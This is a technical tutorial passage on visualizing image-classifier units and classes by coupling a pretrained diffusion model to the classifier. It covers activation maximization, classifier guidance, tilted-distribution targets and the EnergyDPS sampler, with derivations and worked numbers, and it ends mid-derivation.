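# Coupling a pretrained diffusion model to an image classifier to visualize its units and classes

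## Activation maximization, diffusion models and four ways to join them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its intermediate layers compute numbers called activations. Feature visualization explains an activation or output by showing an image that makes it large. The value can belong to a single neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position of the image), a learned direction that combines many neurons, or a class output. All of these are commonly called units.

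One family of methods uses two networks together to make the picture. The classifier determines how to change an image so that the unit responds more strongly. A pretrained diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, keeps the result looking like a photograph. Neither network needs retraining. They are difficult to combine because a diffusion model works on noisy images for nearly all of its run, while classifiers are typically trained on clean ones.

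A simpler approach, which needs no generator, is to run a large collection of photographs through the classifier and keep those that produce the highest activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that the most informative image may not be in the collection, and that a photograph usually contains several things. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

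### Gradient ascent on pixels

Activation maximization drops the collection and searches over all possible images. Let $s(x)$ be the score, the single number computed from the classifier on image $x$ that ought to go up. The basic update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The procedure starts from random pixels. Backpropagation gives the effect of each pixel value on $s$, every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises $s$, and the loop repeats until the activation passes a threshold or the step budget runs out. This is the algorithm that trains neural networks with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the input moves.

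Used alone, activation maximization produces useless visualizations. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early AlexNet-type classifier. CaffeNet classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Starting from a photograph instead of random pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, such as a barely altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

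The reason is that $s(x)$ contains no term for what photographs look like. CaffeNet takes 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search has 154,587 numbers to set, and almost none of the possible settings produce a recognizable image. Training constrained the classifier's behaviour on photographs but constrained it only weakly on other images. Gradient ascent shifts each pixel separately, and thousands of tiny effects add up to a large activation. Neighbouring pixels shift with little coordination, so a high-frequency pattern accumulates. Larger structures can also be unrealistic. An image optimized for "bell pepper" may show pieces of shiny green skin scattered over the frame, because adding another piece raises the activation more easily than arranging the existing pieces into a whole pepper.

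Early remedies were designed by hand. One subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ such as total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another, MACO, fixes the magnitudes of the image's Fourier components to those of a typical image and optimizes only their phases. These help, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that MACO still produced highly repetitive patterns on a ResNet50 and a large vision transformer.

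*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such penalties fall short. Maximizing $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a density proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The penalty is therefore an assumption about which images are common, and a crude assumption such as "photographs are smooth" visibly affects the resulting image. Even with a better penalty, the most probable image can look quite unlike a typical sample because the space has so many dimensions.

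The obvious next move is to learn the assumption from data. Nguyen and colleagues write the update for a class $y$ as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta_1 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \eta_2 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \text{noise}.$$

The first gradient comes from the classifier. The second points towards more probable images, regardless of what they show, and the added noise keeps the procedure from settling on one point. Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, but the update uses only the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which a diffusion model closely approximates.

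### What a diffusion model computes

A diffusion model rests on a network that estimates noise. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, one takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, often 1,000. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. (Some papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this quantity and keep $\alpha_t$ for the factor of a single step, a common source of bugs when combining formulas.) The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ receives the noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate of $\epsilon$. Training minimizes the squared error

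$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2$$

over random images, random noise and random steps.

Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$, with the estimated noise in place of the true noise, gives the predicted clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

This estimates the final image at any sampling step with one forward pass through the denoiser. Its accuracy depends heavily on $t$. An error in the noise estimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ in $\hat{x}_0$, a factor of about a third when $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and about ten when $\alpha_t = 0.01$. Early in sampling, even a perfect denoiser gives a blurred prediction, because many different photographs could have produced a very noisy $x_t$ and the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average.

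Generating an image means running the process backwards from pure noise $x_T$. The first diffusion models added a little fresh noise at each step. Song and colleagues proposed a deterministic alternative, the denoising diffusion implicit model or DDIM, whose step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Each step estimates the clean image, then mixes the estimated noise back in at a slightly lower level. DDIM can skip most of the steps, and Song and colleagues reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with the original procedure. DDIM also adds no new randomness during sampling, so the starting noise alone determines the finished image (for a given prompt, if the model takes one). When attaching a classifier, it therefore makes sense to differentiate the image with respect to that noise.

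Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which runs the same steps on a compressed representation $z$ instead of on pixels. An encoder compresses images into this representation for training, and a decoder $D$ turns the final $z_0$ into an image. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), a framework for investigating classifiers with Stable Diffusion, uses the DDIM step above with $z$ in place of $x$. The classifier accepts only pixels, so the score becomes $s(D(z_0))$ and every gradient must also pass back through the decoder. Stable Diffusion's denoiser also takes a text prompt. An empty prompt makes it a general image generator, which is often useful when the classifier should determine the content.

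### From predicted noise to the gradient of a density

The link between noise prediction and $\nabla \log p(x)$ takes only a few lines. Suppose first that $x_t$ came from one known clean image $x_0$. Then $x_t$ follows a Gaussian centred on $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with variance $1-\alpha_t$, and the gradient of its log density is

$$-\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\alpha_t} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}} .$$

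In reality $x_0$ is unknown. The gradient for the whole population of noisy images is the average of this expression over all clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, each weighted by its probability given $x_t$. That requires the average noise given $x_t$, and the average is exactly what a network approximates when its training minimizes squared error. Hence

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}} .$$

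So removing a little of the predicted noise moves an image toward higher probability. Diffusion papers call the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image the "score function", which is unrelated to the classifier score $s(x)$.

The approximation applies only to the density of *noisy* images at level $t$. The denoiser was never trained on clean images labeled as noisy, so the formula cannot simply replace $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ in the pixel update of Nguyen and colleagues. A smaller problem, which Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, is that the denoiser is an unconstrained network, so its output need not be the exact gradient of any function.

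### Classifier guidance, and why it needs a special classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made the best-known use of this gradient. Their aim was better pictures of a requested class, with no thought of explaining the classifier, but the construction is the ancestor of the methods that do. Bayes' rule splits the gradient for noisy images of class $y$ into two parts:

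$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The denoiser provides the first part and a classifier the second. Converting the sum back into units of noise gives a guided noise estimate,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

and the DDIM step then runs with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. The factor $w$ is the guidance strength. (The published pseudocode for the DDIM version lists it as an input and then leaves it out of the update, so anyone copying that algorithm has to put it back.) For samplers that add fresh noise, Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the classifier's gradient by $w$ and by the variance of the step, and shift the mean of the step by the result.

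Bayes' rule calls for $w = 1$, but in practice this was too weak. With an unconditional ImageNet model, the classifier gave the samples a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet on inspection they did not show that class. A classifier can therefore assign a substantial probability to a class that a person cannot see in the image, which matters when these images are used as explanations. Larger values of $w$ brought the probability close to 100% and made the class visible. Raising $w$ from 1 to 10 lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, from 33.0 to 12.0. It also reduced variety, as recall, a measure of how much of the range of real images the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

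Raising $w$ means targeting $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$, a tilted distribution that gives more probability to images with a high score. Guided sampling only approximates this target. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the reverse process assumes the guided distributions at successive noise levels are noisier and cleaner versions of one another, which is generally false because adding noise and multiplying distributions do not commute. The assumption does hold when $w = 1$ and the classifier of noisy images is perfect. Extra random-walk steps at each noise level can remove the bias but require more computation.

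The term $p(y \mid x_t)$ has to be meaningful for images at every noise level, which rules out ordinary classifiers. Dhariwal and Nichol met this requirement by training a new classifier on images with the same noise as the diffusion model's own training data. Nearly all existing classifiers are noise-unaware, meaning they were trained on clean images. Sampling starts from pure noise, where a noise-unaware classifier's gradient carries no useful information about the class. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) states that using an off-the-shelf network for this term does not work in practice.

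Retraining the classifier on noisy images closes the gap, and for image generation the only drawback is the extra training. For visualization, the more basic problem is that a retrained classifier is a different network. Its class outputs may be roughly comparable with the old ones, but it may have no neuron that corresponds to the one being explained. The sampling procedure therefore has to adapt to the original classifier. Classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image systems now use, cannot explain a classifier either, because it combines two outputs of the diffusion model and involves no external classifier.

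### Four ways to give the classifier a clean image

All four couplings solve the problem by evaluating the classifier on something that resembles a clean image. They differ in where that image comes from and what the gradient changes.

The most direct solution resembles classifier guidance. At each sampling step, it computes $\hat{x}_0$, evaluates the score $s(\hat{x}_0)$, and differentiates that score with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. Backpropagation passes through the classifier and then the denoiser, because $\hat{x}_0$ depends on $x_t$ partly through $\epsilon_\theta$. Zhou and colleagues visualize features of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, this way, adding the gradient to the result of each ordinary reverse step.

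Universal guidance, the method of Bansal and colleagues, also evaluates the classifier on $\hat{x}_0$, but corrects the noise estimate. Forward guidance differentiates through the denoiser as just described. Backward guidance finds a change to $\hat{x}_0$ that improves the classifier objective and converts it algebraically into a new noise estimate, which avoids a backward pass through the denoiser. The method can also add noise again and repeat a step several times before moving on.

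Latent optimization changes the sampler's inputs but not its rules. Augustin and colleagues run the whole deterministic sampler, decode and score the finished image, and carry the gradient back through every step to the starting noise and the text conditioning. The classifier therefore sees the finished image instead of a blurry estimate of it, but each update requires a complete sampling run forwards and backwards. The idea is older than diffusion models. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same search through the input code of a generative adversarial network. It produced far more natural images than pixel optimization, though with limited variety.

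Optimization with the denoiser as a regularizer is the method closest to the original pixel update. It again optimizes a plain image, which the classifier scores directly. To correct the image towards photographs, it adds known noise to the current image, runs the denoiser on the result, and uses the gap between the predicted and the added noise. This technique, called score distillation, satisfies the condition that the denoiser should only receive noisy inputs. It uses the gap directly as the direction of the correction, without differentiating through the denoiser.

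With a latent diffusion model, the classifier's gradients also have to pass through the image decoder to reach the latent that the sampler works on. The last column of the table concerns only the denoiser.

| Method | What changes | Where the classifier is evaluated | Gradients through the denoiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the predicted clean image | The noisy image, at each sampling step | Predicted clean image | Yes, one step at a time |
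| Universal guidance | The noise estimate, at each sampling step | Predicted clean image (in the backward part, also edited versions of it) | Forward part yes, backward part no |
| Latent optimization | The starting noise, sometimes also the conditioning | Finished image | Yes, through all sampling steps |
| Pixel optimization with the denoiser as a regularizer | The pixels of the image | The current image itself | No |

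## Defining the activation to raise and the level to aim for

Each of the four methods raises a score $s(x)$. Before sampling starts, the user has to choose the score and decide how far to raise it.

### Scores for a class

A classifier computes one unbounded number per class, the logit $a_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(a_y)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)} .$$

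The score for a class can be its logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The logit has the gradient $\nabla a_y$, and the other two have

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla a_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla a_j, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\,\nabla \log p_y .$$

The gradient of a class's logit contains no terms for other classes. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike, and another class can even end up with a higher logit. The log-probability's gradient subtracts the other classes' gradients, so maximizing it favours features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala. To study one such pair, a user can maximize $a_y - a_k$, which equals $\log p_y - \log p_k$ and does not depend on the other classes' logits.

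The plain probability $p_y$ is hard to optimize because its gradient is the gradient of $\log p_y$ multiplied by $p_y$. If a thousand-class network initially assigns the target a probability of 0.001, the gradient is a thousand times smaller than that of the log-probability, and no single step size works for both the start and the end of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this explains the poor results of early attempts.

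The log-probability also flattens near $p_y = 1$. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes sampling runs in which an overconfident classifier reaches that state early, so the remaining steps are practically unguided. A logit has no upper limit, and in the adversarial attacks plotted in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019), it kept climbing long after the probability had levelled off. A logit score therefore needs a stopping level, and a reported probability of 1.00 doesn't show how far the optimization raised the logit.

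There is still a case for the logit when the question is about the output neuron itself. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses it because a high probability can come from low rival logits while the target's own logit stays modest. The log-probability is better for studying what makes the classifier choose the class, because it includes the comparison with rivals. Bayes' rule also justifies using the log-probability, which is why *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) builds its guidance on it.

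*DAM* (2024) compared the logit, probability and log-probability as objectives under a diffusion prior, though for classifiers of 3D point clouds. The logit had a 99.0% success rate but scored only 1.049 on a measure of representativeness and diversity whose minimum is 1.0. The log-probability scored 1.781 but had a success rate of only 61.5%. Shapes from the logit had more stray points, and shapes from the plain probability were malformed. Maximizing the logit keeps changing the shape after the class is already clear, which would explain the high success rate and low variety. It is unknown whether the gap is as large for photographs. The log-probability still looks like the better default for a class, with the logit reported next to it.

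To compare two classifiers, Augustin and colleagues maximize the difference between the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. A difference of logits would be hard to interpret, because adding a constant to all of one network's logits changes the difference but not that network's predictions.

### Scores for a feature map

Inside the network, a channel or learned feature has a value at every position. Zhou and colleagues take their features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Each feature $k$ has a 16 by 16 activation map $A_k(x)$, and the user must reduce its 256 values to one.

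Taking the maximum works well for searching a collection, because it also shows where in the image the evidence is. *D-Scope* (2026), which catalogues features of an image-generating transformer, finds the patch with the largest activation in each image and ranks images by that value. The maximum is less convenient in gradient ascent, because its gradient starts from a single position that can jump between steps. The mean has a gradient at every position, but a small object that activates one position adds only 1/256 of its peak to the score, and covering the frame with copies of the object raises the score further.

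Zhou and colleagues mix the two:

$$s_k(x) = 0.3\,\max_{u,v} A_k(x)_{u,v} + 0.7\,\frac{1}{256}\sum_{u,v}\max\big(A_k(x)_{u,v},\,0\big).$$

The second term averages only the positive part, so negative values elsewhere cannot cancel a response. If the feature is 20 at one position and 0 at the others, the score is 6.05, almost all of it from the maximum. The strongest position has about 111 times as much influence on the score as any other active position, so the gradient mostly strengthens the response there and raises the others only weakly.

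According to Zhou and colleagues, the mixture is more stable than the pure maximum and helps suppress repetitive textures. They give no figures for this, and the formula gives some reason to doubt the claim about textures. If the feature reached 20 at all 256 positions, the mixture's score would rise from 6.05 to 20, whereas the pure maximum would not change. Both are worth trying on a few features before choosing one.

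They also switch the guidance off at any step where the score exceeds a cap, so that only the diffusion prior shapes the image at that step. This is equivalent to replacing $s(x)$ with $\min(s(x), c)$, where $c$ is the cap, because its gradient is zero above $c$. They set the cap relative to the target activation to prevent a few extreme activations from dominating a run.

The transcoder produces sparse features by keeping the 64 largest at each position and setting the rest to zero. A score computed after this step has no gradient at positions where the chosen feature was set to zero, which may be every position at the start of a run. The values before this step do have a gradient, so they are safer to use when starting a run.

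### Between the generated image and the classifier

A diffusion model usually produces pixel values between −1 and 1, often at 256 or 512 pixels a side. A typical ImageNet classifier takes images 224 pixels a side with values between 0 and 1, then normalizes each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Resizing, rescaling and normalization are all part of $s(x)$, and the gradient has to pass through them. Resizing needs a differentiable interpolation that smooths before it shrinks. Otherwise the classifier's input depends on only some of the pixels, and the gradient changes only those. Hard clipping gives a zero gradient to any pixel outside the allowed range. Dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225 makes the gradient more than four times larger, so a guidance strength tuned with one preprocessing chain will not work the same way with another.

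Errors at this step can be mistaken for findings. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on images with swapped colour channels, and its visualizations came out in the swapped colours. Accidentally swapping the channels between the generator and the classifier could produce the same effect, and a reader would attribute the odd colours to the unit.

Many pipelines also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each evaluation. *SALVE* (2025) does this at every step when it visualizes sparse autoencoder features, to discourage high-frequency artifacts. The procedure then increases the average score over the transformed copies, so a pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment adds little. The transformations should stay small because some units depend on properties such as orientation. If a unit detects vertical edges, for example, large rotations would hide that dependence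 in the result. The final activation should be measured on the finished image, without any transformation.

### One best image or typical images

Once the score is fixed, one goal is to find the single image that maximizes it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a class prototype as the image that maximizes $\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, but this crude penalty gives mostly gray pictures with a few edges. Augustin and colleagues also optimize one image at a time, but use Stable Diffusion in place of the penalty. Optimizing a single image is reasonable for finding failures, because one convincing image on which two classifiers disagree is already useful.

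The other target is the range of images that typically activate the unit. Here the answer is a distribution $q$. It should give a high average score and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x)\,\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big)\,dx ,$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. They look for the $q$ with the smallest divergence among those whose average score is at least $m$. The solution is the tilted distribution

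$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\beta)}\,e^{\beta s(x)}\,p(x) ,$$

where the constant $Z(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta s(x)}$ over ordinary images and makes the total probability 1.

The proof is short. For any $q$, substituting the definition of $q_\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta).$$

The first term on the right is never negative and the average score is at least $m$, so for $\beta \ge 0$ the divergence from $p$ is at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. If we choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has an average score of exactly $m$, then $q_\beta$ is the only distribution that reaches this bound. If ordinary images already average $m$ or more, we set $\beta = 0$, which leaves the prior unchanged.

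Under the tilt, if two images are equally common and one scores 2 points higher, it becomes $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely as the other. With $s(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$, the formula becomes $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^\beta$, the target of classifier guidance with guidance strength $\beta$. For a logit or a feature activation, $\beta$ has no natural value because it depends on the units of the score. If the score is multiplied by ten, $\beta$ must be divided by ten to keep the same distribution.

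The best single image under the same trade-off is the mode of $q_\beta$, the point where $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ is largest. Because the mode is only one point, it need not resemble a typical sample, a weakness it shares with the hand-designed penalties.

### Tilt against threshold

A more familiar way to get a set of images is to keep every image that scores above a threshold $h$, much like picking the top few photographs from a dataset. Thresholding also solves a KL problem, but it requires every image to score above $h$, while the tilt requires only a high average. Zhou and colleagues object that when high scores are rare, most of the images that pass score just above the threshold. A small increase in $h$ then removes many of them and can change what the feature seems to mean.

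Suppose, for example, that the scores of ordinary images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we want an average of 2. Tilting with $\beta = 2$ shifts the distribution to mean 2 without changing its spread, and the divergence is 2.0. A threshold must be about 1.57 to give the same average. It keeps just under 6% of ordinary images, and the divergence is about 2.85.

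A practical disadvantage of the tilt is that about one image in six scores below 1, so about half of all sets of four samples contain at least one of these weak images. Printing each sample's activation under it avoids confusion.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two constraints in two dimensions. Their prior has four Gaussian modes at the corners of a square. The score depends only on direction. It is 0 towards one corner, 8 towards the opposite one, and 4 on average. They set $\beta$ and $h$ to give the same average score, then measured the total variation distance to the prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They also raised the required average by 0.08 and measured how far each distribution moved.

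| Average score | Distance to prior, tilt | Distance to prior, threshold | Movement, tilt | Movement, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 0.418 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.620 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

The tilt stays closer to the prior at every level. The proof above covers only the KL divergence, so the total variation result adds some support. But the test reweighted samples from a prior with a known formula and used no diffusion sampler. It supports the tilt as a target but doesn't show how well a sampler for real images can reach it.

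### Choosing a level and matching it

A feature can appear to mean different things at different activation levels. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS, their guided sampler, to generate images for one feature at rising activations. At low activations, the images showed green court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. At high activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently while the surroundings varied. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to generate images at several levels. Real photographs provide a sensible upper level, and Zhou and colleagues use the activation of the top four ImageNet images.

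A fair comparison between methods also needs equal activation, because images become less realistic as activation rises. For another feature, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 unguided samples with guided ones using the kernel Inception distance, a measure of how far the statistics of two image sets differ. The distance was 0.32 for a second unguided set, and 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 for guided sets with mean activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17. A method that stops at an activation of 6 will therefore produce more natural-looking images than one that reaches 16, even if it is the worse method.

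In practice the activations match only approximately. Over 100 random features, the mean activations were 16.51 for MACO, 16.20 for EnergyDPS and 15.34 for DiffExplainer, which optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion. Some methods never reach the target level. DEXTER, which searches for a prompt made of actual words, reached 1.4 on a feature where the others reached about 15, so its image quality hardly matters. For class outputs, the match should use logits or log-odds, because two images can both have a probability of 0.999 but very different logits.

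Images with similar activation can also differ in content. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective, which scored how well the image matched a text about a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content of the images changed greatly. Adding a prompt or a class term to the score is therefore likely to change what the image shows.

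A bisection search can find $\beta$, because the average score under $q_\beta$ never falls as $\beta$ grows (its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the score). Each step tries a value of $\beta$, measures the average score, and halves the search interval according to whether that average is above or below the required level. In the two-dimensional test, one set of prior samples was enough for every trial value, with each sample weighted by $\exp(\beta s(x))$. This shortcut usually fails for image features. The feature in the realism measurement averaged 0.001 on unguided samples, so hardly any of them would have significant weight at a level of 16. Each trial value then needs a new batch of guided images, preferably from the same starting noise so that chance differences between batches do not affect the search. A real sampler only approximates the tilt and may need a different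 $\beta$ from the one in the formula, so the measured activation is the number to report.

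## Guiding the sampler with gradients taken on the predicted clean image

Drawing images from the tilted distribution requires a sampler. The simplest option keeps the diffusion model's reverse sampling and, at every step, shifts the sample slightly in the direction that raises the score of the predicted clean image. Zhou and colleagues built EnergyDPS from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues developed for reconstructing damaged images.

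### Diffusion posterior sampling

DPS solves inverse problems, where we have a measurement $y$, such as a blurred photograph, know the operation $\mathcal{A}$ that produced it, and want plausible originals. As in classifier guidance, Bayes' rule splits the gradient into two terms, with the measurement in place of the class. The denoiser again supplies one term. The other, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$, is difficult to compute because $\mathcal{A}$ was applied to a clean image and $x_t$ is noisy. DPS approximates it by evaluating the likelihood of $y$ at the predicted clean image $\hat{x}_0$. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, each step then slightly reduces $\lVert y - \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0) \rVert^2$. DPS also works when $\mathcal{A}$ is nonlinear, as in phase retrieval, where the instrument records the magnitudes of an image's Fourier components but not their phases.

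An activation is another nonlinear function of an image, so Zhou and colleagues replace the measurement term with $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$ and keep the rest of DPS unchanged. With a measurement, the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the match improves. But an activation has no target value, so its gradient can stay large no matter how high the activation already is. EnergyDPS therefore needs the cap that switches guidance off above a chosen level.

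### One guided step

Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step $t$:

1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ and keep the computation graph, so that gradients can flow back later.
2. Compute the predicted clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from $x_t$ and the estimated noise.
3. Resize and normalize $\hat{x}_0$ for the classifier, run the classifier, and compute $s(\hat{x}_0)$.
4. Backpropagate from the score to $x_t$, through the classifier, the preprocessing and the denoiser. The result is $\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0)$.
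5. Take the ordinary reverse step and add the scaled gradient.

Write $a_t = \alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ for the factor of a single step. The ordinary step has the mean

$$\mu_t = \frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,(1-\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\alpha_t}\,x_t + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,(1-a_t)}{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0 ,$$

and the guided step is

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z + \zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0).$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, $\sigma_t$ is the sampler's usual noise level for that step, and $\zeta_t$ is a step size. The update computes the gradient at $x_t$ but adds it to $x_{t-1}$.

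The mean above is the standard one, which DPS uses. Algorithm 1 of Zhou and colleagues has a different coefficient on $x_t$, which looks like a misprint. The square root extends over the whole numerator, and the cumulative factor replaces the single-step one, giving $\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_{t-1})}/(1-\alpha_t)$ in the notation used here. On a common thousand-step schedule, the standard coefficient is about 0.99 when $\alpha_t = 0.01$ and 0.98 when $\alpha_t = 0.9$, while the printed one would be about 0.1 and 3. Only the standard formula gives the correct mean, $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,x_0$, for a noise-free input $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with a perfect prediction. Zhou and colleagues say that they follow the DPS procedure unchanged, so the error probably affects only the printed algorithm.

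The algorithm also assumes a network that outputs the gradient of the log density. Most published checkpoints output the predicted noise instead, and dividing it by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ gives this gradient.

If the extra gradient were an exact correction to $\nabla \log p(x_t)$, the correct step size in the reverse step would be $\zeta_t = (1-a_t)/\sqrt{a_t}$. On the same common schedule, this falls from about 0.02 at the start of sampling to 0.0001 at the end. A constant $\zeta_t$ therefore gives the late steps up to 200 times more relative weight than the formula does, and the $\beta$ in the code no longer matches the $\beta$ of the tilted distribution. Zhou and colleagues take their step sizes from DPS and set a guidance learning rate of 0.1. These values are at best a starting point for another unit, because gradients differ in size between layers and classifiers.

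After each update, the code should detach $x_{t-1}$ from the graph, or memory use will grow with every step. Many samplers also clip $\hat{x}_0$ to the valid pixel range, but the code should compute the score from the unclipped version, since using the clipped one can spoil a run.

### What the backward pass through the denoiser does

Step 4 is the expensive one. *Injecting Measurement Information* makes the general point for DPS-type solvers: *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) reports that backpropagating through the diffusion model significantly increases run time. The extra computation does more than account for how $\hat{x}_0$ depends on $x_t$. By the chain rule,

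$$\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0) = J^\top \,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} s(\hat{x}_0), \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}.$$

For a perfect denoiser, $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. Differentiating that average gives

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t),$$

where the covariance describes how those candidate images differ from one another. If every candidate has a dog in the middle and they differ only in the direction of its head, the gradient can change the head but can hardly turn the dog into a car. A pixel-level noise pattern that occurs in none of the candidates is also filtered out, even when the classifier responds to it strongly.

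A trained denoiser only approximates this filter, but the formula still explains why the same classifier gradient can produce noise in pixel optimization and recognizable changes in guided sampling. It also shows that the filter, while blocking changes that photographs never contain, lets through any change that is plausible in a photograph, even one that means nothing to a person.

### Scoring an average instead of averaging over images

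The method has a systematic error, because it scores one averaged image where the exact calculation considers every candidate separately. To find the exact correction, start from the tilted distribution and add noise up to level $t$. The resulting density is

$$q_{\beta,t}(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z(\beta)}\;p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the density of ordinary images with the same amount of noise, and the expectation runs over all clean images compatible with $x_t$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the denoiser's usual term plus a correction. EnergyDPS replaces that correction with a simpler one:

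$$\text{exact:}\;\; \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big] \qquad\qquad \text{EnergyDPS:}\;\; \beta\,\nabla_{x_t}\, s\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big).$$

Suppose a noisy image could have come from only two photographs. Photograph $A$ shows a dog facing left and has probability $p$. Photograph $B$ shows the same dog facing right and has probability $1-p$. The predicted clean image is $pA + (1-p)B$, a double exposure that shows a dog with two faint heads and matches no photograph in the prior.

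Let the unit respond to left-facing heads, with $s(A) = 4$, $s(B) = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. The exact correction is

$$\frac{e^{\beta s(A)} - e^{\beta s(B)}}{p\,e^{\beta s(A)} + (1-p)\,e^{\beta s(B)}}\;\nabla_{x_t}\, p ,$$

which equals $1.93\,\nabla p$ when the two photographs are equally likely. It pushes the noisy image towards the left-facing dog. The EnergyDPS correction is

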